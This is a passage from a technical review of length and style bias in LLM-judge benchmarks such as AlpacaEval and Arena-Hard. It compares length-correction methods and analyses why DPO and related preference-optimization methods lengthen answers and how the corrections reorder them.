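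Users of AlpacaEval had proposed two other corrections. The length-balanced win rate divides the prompts into those where the tested model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, computes a win rate for each group, and averages the two. Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 700 prompts and wins 60% of them, and writes the shorter one on 105 and wins 30%. Its raw win rate is 56%, and its length-balanced win rate is 45%. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw figure by a logistic function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues compared all of them:

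| Score | Points gained by truncation | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Length balancing is the most fragile because a group can be very small. If a model writes the longer answer on only five prompts, half of its score depends on those five. Length normalization does well for such a simple formula and is more robust to truncation than the regression. Dubois and colleagues chose the regression because it did best on the other two measures, and because a win rate divided by a function of length no longer behaves like a win rate.

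### Is length only a distortion?

Dubois and colleagues treat length as what causal inference calls a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. The choice of model affects the judge's verdict directly, for example through the correctness of the answers, and indirectly, because models write answers of different lengths and the judge responds to length. The LC win rate estimates only the direct effect, so it measures quality only if the entire indirect effect is unwanted.

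The case for removing the effect of length is partly practical. Dubois and colleagues argue that an evaluation should put content ahead of style. Because people read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, they add, a line in the prompt should not change the order. They also warn that length may become a poorer guide to human preference once developers optimize for it. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short, which suggests that judges can value length over truth.

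Correcting for length is difficult because longer answers often contain more substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which describes a similar correction for Chatbot Arena, gives the example of a reasoning question. A model that works through the problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. A regression on existing answers can't separate the effect of the extra words from the effect of the better reasoning. AlpacaEval's regression estimates the length coefficient by comparing prompts on which a model wrote a lot with prompts on which it wrote little. If the model writes longer answers on the prompts it handles better, the coefficient includes some of the effect of answer quality, and the correction removes that from the win rate too.

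Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, made this objection with experiments. They propose that a win rate reflects how trustworthy an answer is and how much information it holds. When they repeated each of GPT-4 Turbo's answers three times, the win rate against the single copies fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, while detailed answers that stayed on the subject won. So the judge responded to added information, some of which a user would want, and not just to length. Their measure of information, conditional entropy, is rough, and a request for detail may change an answer in other ways too.

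Hu and colleagues then had 25 people who work with language models vote on the same pairs as the judge. The win rates for GPT-4 Turbo's answers, in per cent, were these:

| Answers | People | Raw | LC | People, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

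The raw win rate is within about five points of the human votes in the first column, while the LC win rate differs from them by up to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the LC win rate is unreliable, but this comparison isn't a fair test. The human voters saw answers of unequal length, whereas the LC win rate estimates what the result would be at equal length.

The last column comes closer to measuring the win rate at equal length. It uses AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues built as an alternative to regression. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five versions of the baseline answers, ranging from 0 to 200 words up to 800 to 1,000, and the benchmark compares each tested answer with the version in the same length range. The LC figures differ from the human votes in this column by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, and the raw figures differ by 13.6, 9.8 and 11.3.

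The LC win rate did less well for two other models in the same experiment. It was 25.7% for concise answers by Llama-3-70B and 31.0% for those by Qwen1.5-72B, but the human win rates against a baseline of similar length were only 7.2% and 8.6%. The LC win rate is closer than the raw win rate to the length-matched human votes in six of the nine comparisons, but its largest errors are much larger, and they all overrate short answers. AdapAlpaca is also an imperfect standard. It shortens the baseline answers to match the tested model's, whereas the regression estimates how the tested model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Keeping the baseline answers within a word range may also make them worse.

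*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many prompts leave the right answer length open. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is on a phone or writing an essay. The LC win rate uses whatever length GPT-4 Turbo's answer happened to have. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had the same length is a simplifying assumption.

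*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* instead states a word limit in each prompt and counts any answer that exceeds it as a loss. On the ordinary benchmark, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo has an LC win rate of 55.0% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 34.4%. With word limits, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts and its win rate was 29.2%, below Llama's 38.5%. This score doesn't reward length for its own sake, but it combines answer quality with the ability to obey a word limit.

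### When the answers are all long

Some of the estimates may be unreliable even if equal length is the right basis for comparison. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs a condition statisticians call positivity, which AlpacaEval does not check. Here, positivity means that a model writes some long answers and some short ones. Without that variation, there is no evidence about how the model would do at the baseline's length.

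If every answer is much longer than the baseline's, the tanh in the length term is close to 1 on every prompt, so the length term is nearly constant, and the model term is already constant. The verdicts then determine little more than the sum of the two terms, and how the fit divides that sum depends more on the penalties on the coefficients than on any evidence about length.

The paper raises this suspicion about one of its own models, a Llama-3-8B-Instruct given supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers. Its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average and its LC win rate rose by 7.0 points, but its best checkpoint gained only 2.5 points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. A model trained with the paper's own preference method gained 7.7 points on MixEval-Hard and 5.1 in LC win rate, with answers 520 characters longer. The suspicion is reasonable but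 not proven, because the two models' best gains were much closer on a later version of MixEval-Hard, at 5.1 and 6.0 points respectively, and the LC win rate covers open-ended writing that MixEval-Hard leaves out.

Hu and colleagues' five sets of baseline answers supply a cleaner test, because one model wrote them all. Compared with the ordinary baseline, which averages 364 words, they scored as follows:

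| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate (%) | LC win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

From the first row to the fourth, the raw win rate rises by 50 points and the LC figure by about 10, which is roughly what Dubois and colleagues found with their verbosity prompts. In the last row, the raw figure falls by 4 points and the LC figure by 18. An 18-point drop after such a small change in the verdicts looks more like a failure of the estimate, though the longest answers may well be worse. The LC figure in that row is probably too low, whereas the fine-tuned Llama's may be too high, so a reader can't just mark down every verbose model by a few points.

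The LC win rate also varies somewhat with length for models whose answers are closer to ordinary length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to follow word limits. Its LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as the limit changed.

### Why method papers prefer the corrected figure

Researchers who propose new DPO variants mostly accept these risks. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends SimPO by giving each preference pair its own target margin. Wu and colleagues compared the method with SimPO and seven other models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaDPO's raw win rate was 38.1% and SimPO's was 38.0%, while their LC win rates were 46.6% and 43.8%. Wu and colleagues write that raw win rates separate the methods poorly, that small differences in them may come from a preference for detailed or attractive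 answers, and that LC win rates better reflect true performance.

The second of these reasons is sound, because a prompt can easily change the raw figure. The first is weaker. A measure can separate two methods because it is more accurate or because it is sensitive to some other difference between them, and a gap of 2.8 points is well within the range of changes that a word limit produced in the Llama experiment.

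Another result in the same paper shows how much depends on the choice. AlphaDPO includes SimPO's length normalization. Wu and colleagues also trained versions without this step, on four setups:

| Setup | LC: with step | LC: without | Raw: with step | Raw: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.6 | 44.4 | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, newer preference data | 58.7 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.3 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 38.4 |
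| Gemma-2-9B | 73.4 | 72.7 | 66.1 | 70.5 |

In every setup, length normalization raises the LC win rate and lowers the raw one, so a researcher's decision to keep or drop the step could depend on which metric they use. Keeping it is right if longer answers are mostly padding, but dropping it may be right if they are mostly content.

Having two figures also gives authors some choice about which to emphasize. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* compares ordinary DPO with its own training method to show that the new method does no harm on the standard benchmark. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, the text cites the raw win rate, which rose from 12.6% to 12.9%. For the two Llama-3 models, whose raw win rates fell, it adds that the LC figures rose. The LC figure for Llama-2-70B-Chat, which fell from 23.3% to 20.5%, appears only in an appendix.

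The method is also used outside AlpacaEval. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025), a study of how to make models write to a given length, fits a linear regression to a judge's grades and sets the length term to zero. Its regression has a single length coefficient for all models and methods, so it assumes that length affects the judge's grades in the same way for all of them. Dubois and colleagues avoided this assumption.

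### Lists, headings and bold type

AlpacaEval's published LC win rate corrects only for length, although Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include other features. *From Lists to Emojis* found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models also favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that models can exploit this to climb the AlpacaEval ranking. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, report that LLM judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

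LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, includes length, headings, bold text and lists in the regression that ranks models from users' votes, a method it calls style control. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. On average, then, correcting for length alone captures most of the effect, though it may not for particular models. Claude 3 Opus moved from 16th place to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length, and to 8th when it controlled only for formatting. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational, so length or formatting may still be proxies for real quality. Later human-vote rankings have kept the approach, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists response length, formatting and loading time among the factors it controls for.

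Preference optimization seems to be a case where formatting matters. Wu and colleagues computed three versions of the Arena-Hard win rate for their methods. These are the results for Llama-3-8B with the newer preference data, in per cent:

| Model | Raw | Length-controlled | Style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| DPO | 33.9 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| IPO | 34.9 | 34.2 | 31.1 |
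| AlphaDPO | 35.7 | 36.3 | 30.8 |

Controlling for length reduces DPO's gain over the SFT model from 11.5 points to 9.3, and controlling for style reduces it to 4.0. The SFT model's win rate hardly changes, so preference optimization probably taught the other models a style that the judge rates highly. IPO keeps more of its gain than DPO does and is 0.3 points ahead of AlphaDPO, a lead too small to mean much.

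Whether a style-controlled figure is fairer depends, as with length, on whether the feature being controlled for makes an answer better. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a textbook chapter from Manning argues that style is tied to the information it conveys and is part of what people value in an answer. Controlling for each such feature also removes some of that value from the score.

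## How much of DPO's measured gain comes from longer answers

DPO tends to both raise a model's win rate and lengthen its answers. DPO more than doubled the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Tulu 2, a family of open chatbots, and made its answers about 40% longer. Some of that gain may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

### Why training lengthens answers

The training data is part of the cause. In two standard sets of human preferences, Park and colleagues found that preferred answers were longer on average than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. Hu and colleagues looked at 14 preference data sets and found that the preferred answers were generally longer. Labels from an LLM judge may add to the imbalance. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on pairs labelled by GPT-4o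 gave answers about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on pairs labelled by a rule based on model size.

But in the two datasets that Park and colleagues measured, the preferred answers were only 5 to 8% longer than the rejected ones, while the DPO-trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

The loss itself may contribute. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the log ratio in DPO's loss is one too:

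$$d(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If training raises the log probability of every token in a preferred answer by 0.01, the log ratio rises by 3 for a 300-token answer but by only 1 for a 100-token answer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long preferred answers, underestimates that of short ones, and learns mostly from the long ones. This account is incomplete because DPO also gives a pair less weight as the gap between its two log ratios grows. A long preferred answer adds more terms to each update, but its pair also reaches a large gap sooner and then gets less weight.

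Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer another derivation. They find that the loss changes more steeply with the probability of the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. Training would then strongly raise the probability of a long answer when it is preferred. When the long answer is rejected, training would mainly lower its probability, which need not make the short one more likely. But training adjusts the model's weights, and the gradient reaches them through log probabilities. The loss is equally steep in the log probabilities of both answers, so the asymmetry disappears. Their remedy, LD-DPO, did produce answers 10 to 40% shorter than DPO's with better scores, but this does not show that the derivation is correct.

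Lu and colleagues also tested their explanation by training the 13B Tulu 2 SFT model separately on two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The preferred answer was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. DPO averaged 51.0% on five checkable benchmarks after the first set and 40.6% after the second, with accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval falling to 6%. SamPO, their variant that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers, raised the second average to 49.7%. The token sum clearly matters with such extreme data. But length predicts the label perfectly in both sets, so DPO may simply have learned from the second that shorter answers are preferred.

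The evidence that the token sum lengthens answers is weaker on ordinary data. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, trained models on MultiPref, a set of judgments by 227 human annotators. If the sum were the main cause of longer answers, SamPO should have shortened them. But SamPO's answers averaged 421 tokens with a 0.5B Qwen model, compared with 385 for DPO, and were about as long as DPO's with an 8B Llama model. Lu and colleagues had found a modest reduction with Tulu 2, from 372 tokens to 339.

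Park and colleagues think the model extrapolates. A DPO-trained model implies a reward $\beta\,d(y)$ for any answer. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variation on answers the trained model wrote. If they are right, training teaches a preference for length that appears only outside the training data, where no label contradicts it. Some of this correlation would probably appear even if the model had learned nothing about length. On average, a model gives its own answers a higher probability than the reference model does, so the log ratio tends to grow with every token.

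In a dialogue experiment by Park and colleagues, DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate peaked at that point, and further training only made the answers longer.

DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. When Lu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, the average length stayed at about 420 tokens. The raw win rate rose only slightly, from 22.6% to 23.3%.

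Lengthening an answer isn't always a fault, either. In MultiPref pairs where one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, annotators chose the longer one about 73% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference data alone can't determine how much of that preference was justified. If every annotator's bias toward length were a little stronger and the true value of length correspondingly lower, their model would predict exactly the same votes.

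### What a reward for length can achieve

The first detailed study of the problem examined RLHF with PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B models in three settings: questions with human preference labels (WebGPT), technical questions with labels from upvotes (Stack), and dialogue with machine-made labels (RLCD). To measure win rates, simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared the trained models' answers with the SFT model's.

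| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens, SFT model → PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

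For the third row, they sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained within groups. That estimate is shaky because the SFT and PPO answers hardly overlapped in length, but a version of PPO held closer to the SFT model gave similar results, with shares of 15%, 57% and 19%.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates came within two points of ordinary PPO in all three settings. The last row suggests that the judge was responding to more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. They suggest that PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model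 discourages padding such as repetition, so the model has to write more descriptive answers to make them longer. The reward models added little that a word count could not, but the answers may still have improved in more than length.

Park and colleagues reduced answer length in DPO training by adding the length penalty of R-DPO to runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the data. With $\beta$ unchanged, the penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate. They also compared R-DPO models trained with a small $\beta$, which lets a model move far from its starting point, with ordinary DPO models trained with a large one. When answers were equally long, the R-DPO models had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. Preference training can evidently improve a judged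 score without lengthening the answers.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues start from the judge's side. They assume that the quality $Q$ that a judge sees in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on two parts:

$$Q(y \mid x) \propto D(y \mid x) + H(y \mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable, for reasons such as correctness, consistency and a lack of toxicity. By definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it grows with length.

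To vary desirability alone, they had GPT-4 Turbo write biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic answers with entropy close to that of its ordinary answers. Each kind won far less than half of its comparisons with the ordinary answers, while answers written to be relevant or logical won more than half. To vary information, they used the concise and detailed answers that their human voters also judged.

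The two parts are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Among the answers written to fixed lengths, those of 800 to 1,000 words had more entropy than those of 600 to 800 words but a lower win rate. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower win rate to a loss of desirability, for example through inconsistency, but then desirability does depend on length in practice. They also don't estimate the weight of each part, so the formula can't divide a gain in win rate between them.

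The judge's preference for answers with more information affects win rates more than training usually does. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-3.5's raw win rate from 15.5% to 29.9% and Llama-3-70B's from 34.3% to 56.5%. The DPO gains in the Tulu 2 comparison below are all under nine points.

### Tulu 2 against baselines of similar length

AdapAlpaca, the benchmark with five sets of baseline answers in different length ranges, gives a more direct estimate. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a request to decide whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a rambling answer of several hundred words to the shorter AlpacaEval baseline, but human voters preferred the baseline. When the baseline was about as long as the rambling answer, GPT-4 and the voters agreed.

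They ran the Tulu 2 models on both benchmarks, before and after DPO:

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 204 → 283 | 193 → 277 | 184 → 267 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval (%) | 3.60 → 8.33 | 4.35 → 10.82 | 7.34 → 15.67 |
| Win rate on AdapAlpaca (%) | 5.84 → 9.04 | 8.07 → 13.17 | 10.94 → 17.90 |
| Gain on AlpacaEval (points) | 4.73 | 6.47 | 8.33 |
| Gain on AdapAlpaca (points) | 3.20 | 5.10 | 6.96 |
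| Share of the gain that disappears | 32% | 21% | 16% |

Matching answer length removes about 1.4 or 1.5 points of DPO's gain in every case, which is between a sixth and a third of the total. The share is smaller for larger models only because their total gain is larger, not because they depend less on length.

Percentage points are also an awkward unit here, because matching on length compares short answers with a shorter and weaker baseline. This raises all six win rates, and a point is easier to gain at 10% than at 4%. Odds allow for this difference, and DPO multiplied the 13B model's odds of winning by 2.7 on AlpacaEval and by 1.7 on AdapAlpaca. In log odds, the scale used in the Bradley-Terry model and the LC regression, roughly 47%, 44% and 33% of the gain disappears for the three sizes. The loss for the 13B model is therefore about a fifth of the gain when measured in points and almost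 half when measured in log odds.

The wide length ranges add more uncertainty. In the range from 200 to 400 words, the baseline answers average 355 words, almost as many as the ordinary baseline's 364. If DPO lengthens an answer from 210 words to 380, the comparison therefore removes almost none of the benefit of the extra length, which makes the remaining gain too large. If DPO lengthens an answer from 190 words to 210, the average baseline answer jumps from 146 words to 355. The model is then compared with a much stronger baseline after adding only 20 words, which makes the remaining gain too small. The SFT models average close to 200 words, so many answers probably cross the 200-word boundary.

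Hu and colleagues describe the remaining gain as an increase in human preference, but GPT-4 Turbo made all the Tulu 2 judgments. Their human voters judged prompted answers from other models.

### Matching compared with regression

Matching uses the judge's actual verdict on every pair, but it compares the model with different baseline answers before and after DPO. The length-controlled (LC) regression keeps the baseline the same, but it relies on a fitted length coefficient that differs between the SFT model and the DPO model.

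With Tulu 2, regression should correct for length more than matching does. The model's answers are mostly shorter than the baseline's both before and after DPO, so regression raises both scores to estimate what they would be at the baseline's length. It raises the SFT model's score more because that model's answers are shorter. Matching makes hardly any correction for answers between 200 and 400 words.

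Lu and colleagues report raw and LC win rates for the released 13B models. After DPO, the raw win rate rose from 5.1% to 11.5% and the LC win rate from 10.0% to 13.7%. The LC correction cuts the gain from 6.4 points to 3.7, or by 42%, which is twice the reduction under matching. Hu and colleagues found almost the same raw gain, so the two reductions differ mainly because of the correction used.

Lu and colleagues also ran DPO themselves from the same SFT model. Their model's answers were about as long as those of the released DPO model (372 versus 382 tokens), but its raw gain of 5.6 points shrank only to 5.0 after correction, a loss of 10%. (In log odds, the two models' losses are about 59% and 42%.) With 805 prompts, a win rate near 11% has a sampling error of about one point, which is enough to produce much of this difference. Neither correction can precisely measure how much of a single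 model's gain comes from length.

If DPO taught Tulu 2 to answer more of the question, some of the gain that disappears under either correction was a real improvement.

A model trained not to write longer answers needs no such correction. Lu and colleagues trained the 13B model with a length-regularized version of DPO based on the work of Park and colleagues. Its answers averaged 250 tokens, compared with 262 for the SFT model. Its raw win rate was 7.5%, compared with 5.1% for the SFT model and 10.7% for ordinary DPO, so it achieved about 43% of ordinary DPO's gain without longer answers. On the five checkable benchmarks, the regularized model averaged 52.6% and ordinary DPO 52.8%, both about three points above the SFT model.

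The MultiPref experiments give a similar figure with a different judge, a reward model that scores each answer. With the 8B Llama, DPO added 68 tokens and raised the average score from 4.85 to 6.52. R-DPO added 8 tokens and raised the score to 5.73, about half as large a gain.

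## The 2024 SimPO comparison and how the length correction reorders it

Preference optimization methods lengthen answers by different amounts, so correcting for length can change their ranking as well as the size of their gains. In May 2024, Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO and posted the best-known comparison of these methods, which they extended twice that year. It includes raw and LC win rates and answer lengths for every method.

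Later papers often copy scores from the 2024 SimPO comparison. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compare their method with baseline scores identical to the 2024 ones, and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) takes the scores of eight methods from the comparison. Copying saves a lot of computing, but it also carries any accident in the original training runs into the new tables.

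### Nine methods and four starting models

The nine methods are DPO, the six variants that recur in reviews (IPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO, R-DPO and SimPO) and two ranking losses, RRHF and SLiC-HF. RRHF compares the average log probabilities of the two answers, and SLiC-HF compares the sums. Both add a fine-tuning term on the preferred answer.

Meng and colleagues applied each method to four SFT models. For the two "Base" setups, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraChat, a public set of dialogues, and then trained them on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. For the two "Instruct" setups, they started from the chat models that Mistral and Meta released. They had each chat model write five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, scored the answers with a small ranking model called PairRM, and kept the best and worst as a pair. The training data in the Instruct setups therefore resemble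 the model's own writing.

The SimPO paper raises the suspicion that earlier papers tuned their baselines too little, which makes a new method look better than it is. It therefore reports trying four learning rates for every method, along with several values of each method's own constants. The listed ranges allow 12 combinations for DPO, 48 for SimPO and R-DPO, and 64 for SLiC-HF. A wider search gives a method more chances of a lucky score, but SLiC-HF's mediocre results suggest that this advantage is small.

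Tuning matters. In a later test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, different learning rates gave SimPO LC win rates from 38.8% to 53.7%. That 14.9-point difference is more than twice SimPO's largest LC lead over DPO anywhere in the study. The highest score came with a large loss on grade-school mathematics.

### SimPO's loss

DPO's score for an answer depends on the reference model, but the trained model later writes answers from its own probabilities alone. Meng and colleagues found that this mismatch is common. Among training pairs that DPO's score ranked correctly, the trained model gave the rejected answer the higher average log probability in almost half. SimPO uses that average, $a(y)$, as the score:

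$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a(y_w) - a(y_l)\,] - \gamma\big), \qquad a(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, |y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is the target margin.

Dividing by length matters because every additional token lowers the total log probability. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens with an average log probability of −0.9, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0. The sums are −270 and −100, so under a loss based on sums the model would appear to strongly favour the rejected answer, and training would have to inflate the probability of the longer, preferred answer. If the loss uses averages, the preferred answer already leads by 0.1.

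In the Mistral-Instruct setup, $\beta$ is 2.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.3. With an average lead of 0.1, the expression inside the logistic function is 2.5 × 0.1 − 0.3, or −0.05, and the loss is 0.72. The expression reaches zero when the average lead is $\gamma/\beta$, or 0.12, at which point a typical token in the preferred answer is about 13% more probable than one in the rejected answer. In the Mistral-Base setup, the corresponding lead is 0.8, which makes the preferred answer's typical token more than twice as probable. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows beyond that point, but more and more slowly.

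The SimPO loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a low learning rate and varied training data, and they concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

### Removing the length normalization

To see which part of the loss does the work, they trained versions without the division by length and versions without the margin. The scores are in per cent:

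| Setup | Version | Raw | LC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | SimPO | 20.8 | 21.5 | 16.6 |
| | no length normalization | 13.2 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| | no margin | 14.3 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | SimPO | 34.8 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| | no length normalization | 19.7 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| | no margin | 34.2 | 30.9 | 20.5 |

Meng and colleagues explain that models trained without length normalization write long, repetitive text. This fits Mistral-Base, whose AlpacaEval 2 answers grew from 1,868 characters to 2,345. But Mistral-Instruct's answers became shorter, from 2,193 characters to 2,067, and its raw win rate still fell by 15 points, so verbosity can't be the whole explanation for that model.

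Raw and LC win rates both fall in both setups when length normalization is removed, so its benefit to SimPO isn't limited to the length-corrected metric. In AlphaDPO, by contrast, length normalization raised the LC win rate and lowered the raw one. Tuning may explain part of SimPO's drop. Without dividing by token count, an answer's score is larger by a factor of that count, often several hundred, so a $\beta$ that suits averages is far too large for sums.

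DPO needs length normalization less than SimPO does because it uses the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the reference model's. Both probabilities are low for long answers, so most of the effect of length cancels. When Meng and colleagues added length normalization to DPO, the LC win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% on Mistral-Base, almost level with SimPO, but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% on Mistral-Instruct. They note that preferred answers are markedly longer than rejected ones only in the Mistral-Base data. Much of SimPO's advantage over DPO on Mistral-Base may therefore come from length normalization, which a developer could add to DPO while keeping the reference model.

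### Three orders on Mistral-Instruct

The length correction reorders the methods most on Mistral-Instruct. The table lists them by average answer length on AlpacaEval 2, shortest first, with each method's rank in brackets. Lengths are in characters, and the baseline model's answers average 2,049.

| Method | Length | Raw (%) | LC (%) | Change | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | 1,784 | 24.5 (7) | 27.3 (2) | +2.8 | 16.1 (9) |
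| DPO | 1,808 | 24.9 (3=) | 26.8 (3) | +1.9 | 16.3 (7) |
| KTO | 1,901 | 23.6 (8) | 24.5 (5=) | +0.9 | 17.9 (6) |
| RRHF | 1,927 | 24.8 (5) | 25.3 (4) | +0.5 | 18.1 (5) |
| ORPO | 2,022 | 24.9 (3=) | 24.5 (5=) | −0.4 | 20.8 (3) |
| IPO | 2,024 | 20.3 (9) | 20.3 (9) | 0.0 | 16.2 (8) |
| SLiC-HF | 2,088 | 24.6 (6) | 24.1 (7) | −0.5 | 18.9 (4) |
| SimPO | 2,193 | 34.8 (1) | 32.1 (1) | −2.7 | 21.0 (2) |
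| CPO | 3,245 | 28.8 (2) | 23.8 (8) | −5.0 | 22.6 (1) |

Ordering the models by their change from raw to LC win rate gives almost the same sequence as ordering them by answer length. Only ORPO and IPO, whose lengths differ by two characters, are out of order. Although the regression fits a separate length coefficient for each model, a reader could have predicted the new ranking fairly well from the raw scores and average lengths.

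After the length correction, CPO falls from second place to eighth. Its loss uses summed log probabilities without a reference model, and its answers are 58% longer than the baseline's. R-DPO, which penalizes length in training, rises from seventh to second. SimPO stays first.

Arena-Hard, which Meng and colleagues report without length correction, gives a third order, with CPO first and R-DPO last. CPO's answers are also the longest, but IPO's are the second longest and IPO finishes eighth, so length alone doesn't guarantee a high rank. Arena-Hard's prompts are mostly technical, and CPO may do better on technical problems.

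Changing the judge also changes the ranking. On MT-Bench, SimPO scores highest with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, at 6.6 out of ten. With GPT-4 as the judge, it scores 7.6, behind SLiC-HF and IPO at 7.8. These differences are small, and Meng and colleagues themselves consider MT-Bench poor at separating the methods.

### The other setups

Elsewhere the correction changes much less. Each cell gives the raw win rate, then the LC win rate:

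| Method | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 10.2 → 11.6 | 8.1 → 10.8 | 28.4 → 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 8.9 → 10.9 | 10.1 → 12.1 | 27.5 → 26.9 |
| DPO | 12.5 → 15.1 | 15.5 → 18.2 | 37.9 → 40.3 |
| IPO | 9.4 → 11.8 | 14.2 → 14.4 | 35.6 → 35.6 |
| CPO | 8.9 → 9.8 | 13.7 → 12.3 | 32.2 → 28.9 |
| KTO | 9.1 → 13.1 | 12.4 → 14.2 | 31.8 → 33.1 |
| ORPO | 12.2 → 14.7 | 10.6 → 12.2 | 27.4 → 28.5 |
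| R-DPO | 12.8 → 17.4 | 14.4 → 17.6 | 37.8 → 41.1 |
| SimPO | 20.8 → 21.5 | 20.3 → 22.0 | 40.5 → 44.7 |

The length correction reverses the order of 12 of the 36 pairs formed by the nine methods on Mistral-Instruct, but only three on Mistral-Base, one on Llama-3-Base and four on Llama-3-Instruct. In the last three setups, SimPO ranks first and DPO and R-DPO take the next two places under either win rate. CPO again does relatively worse after the correction on both Llama models, where it writes the longest answers.

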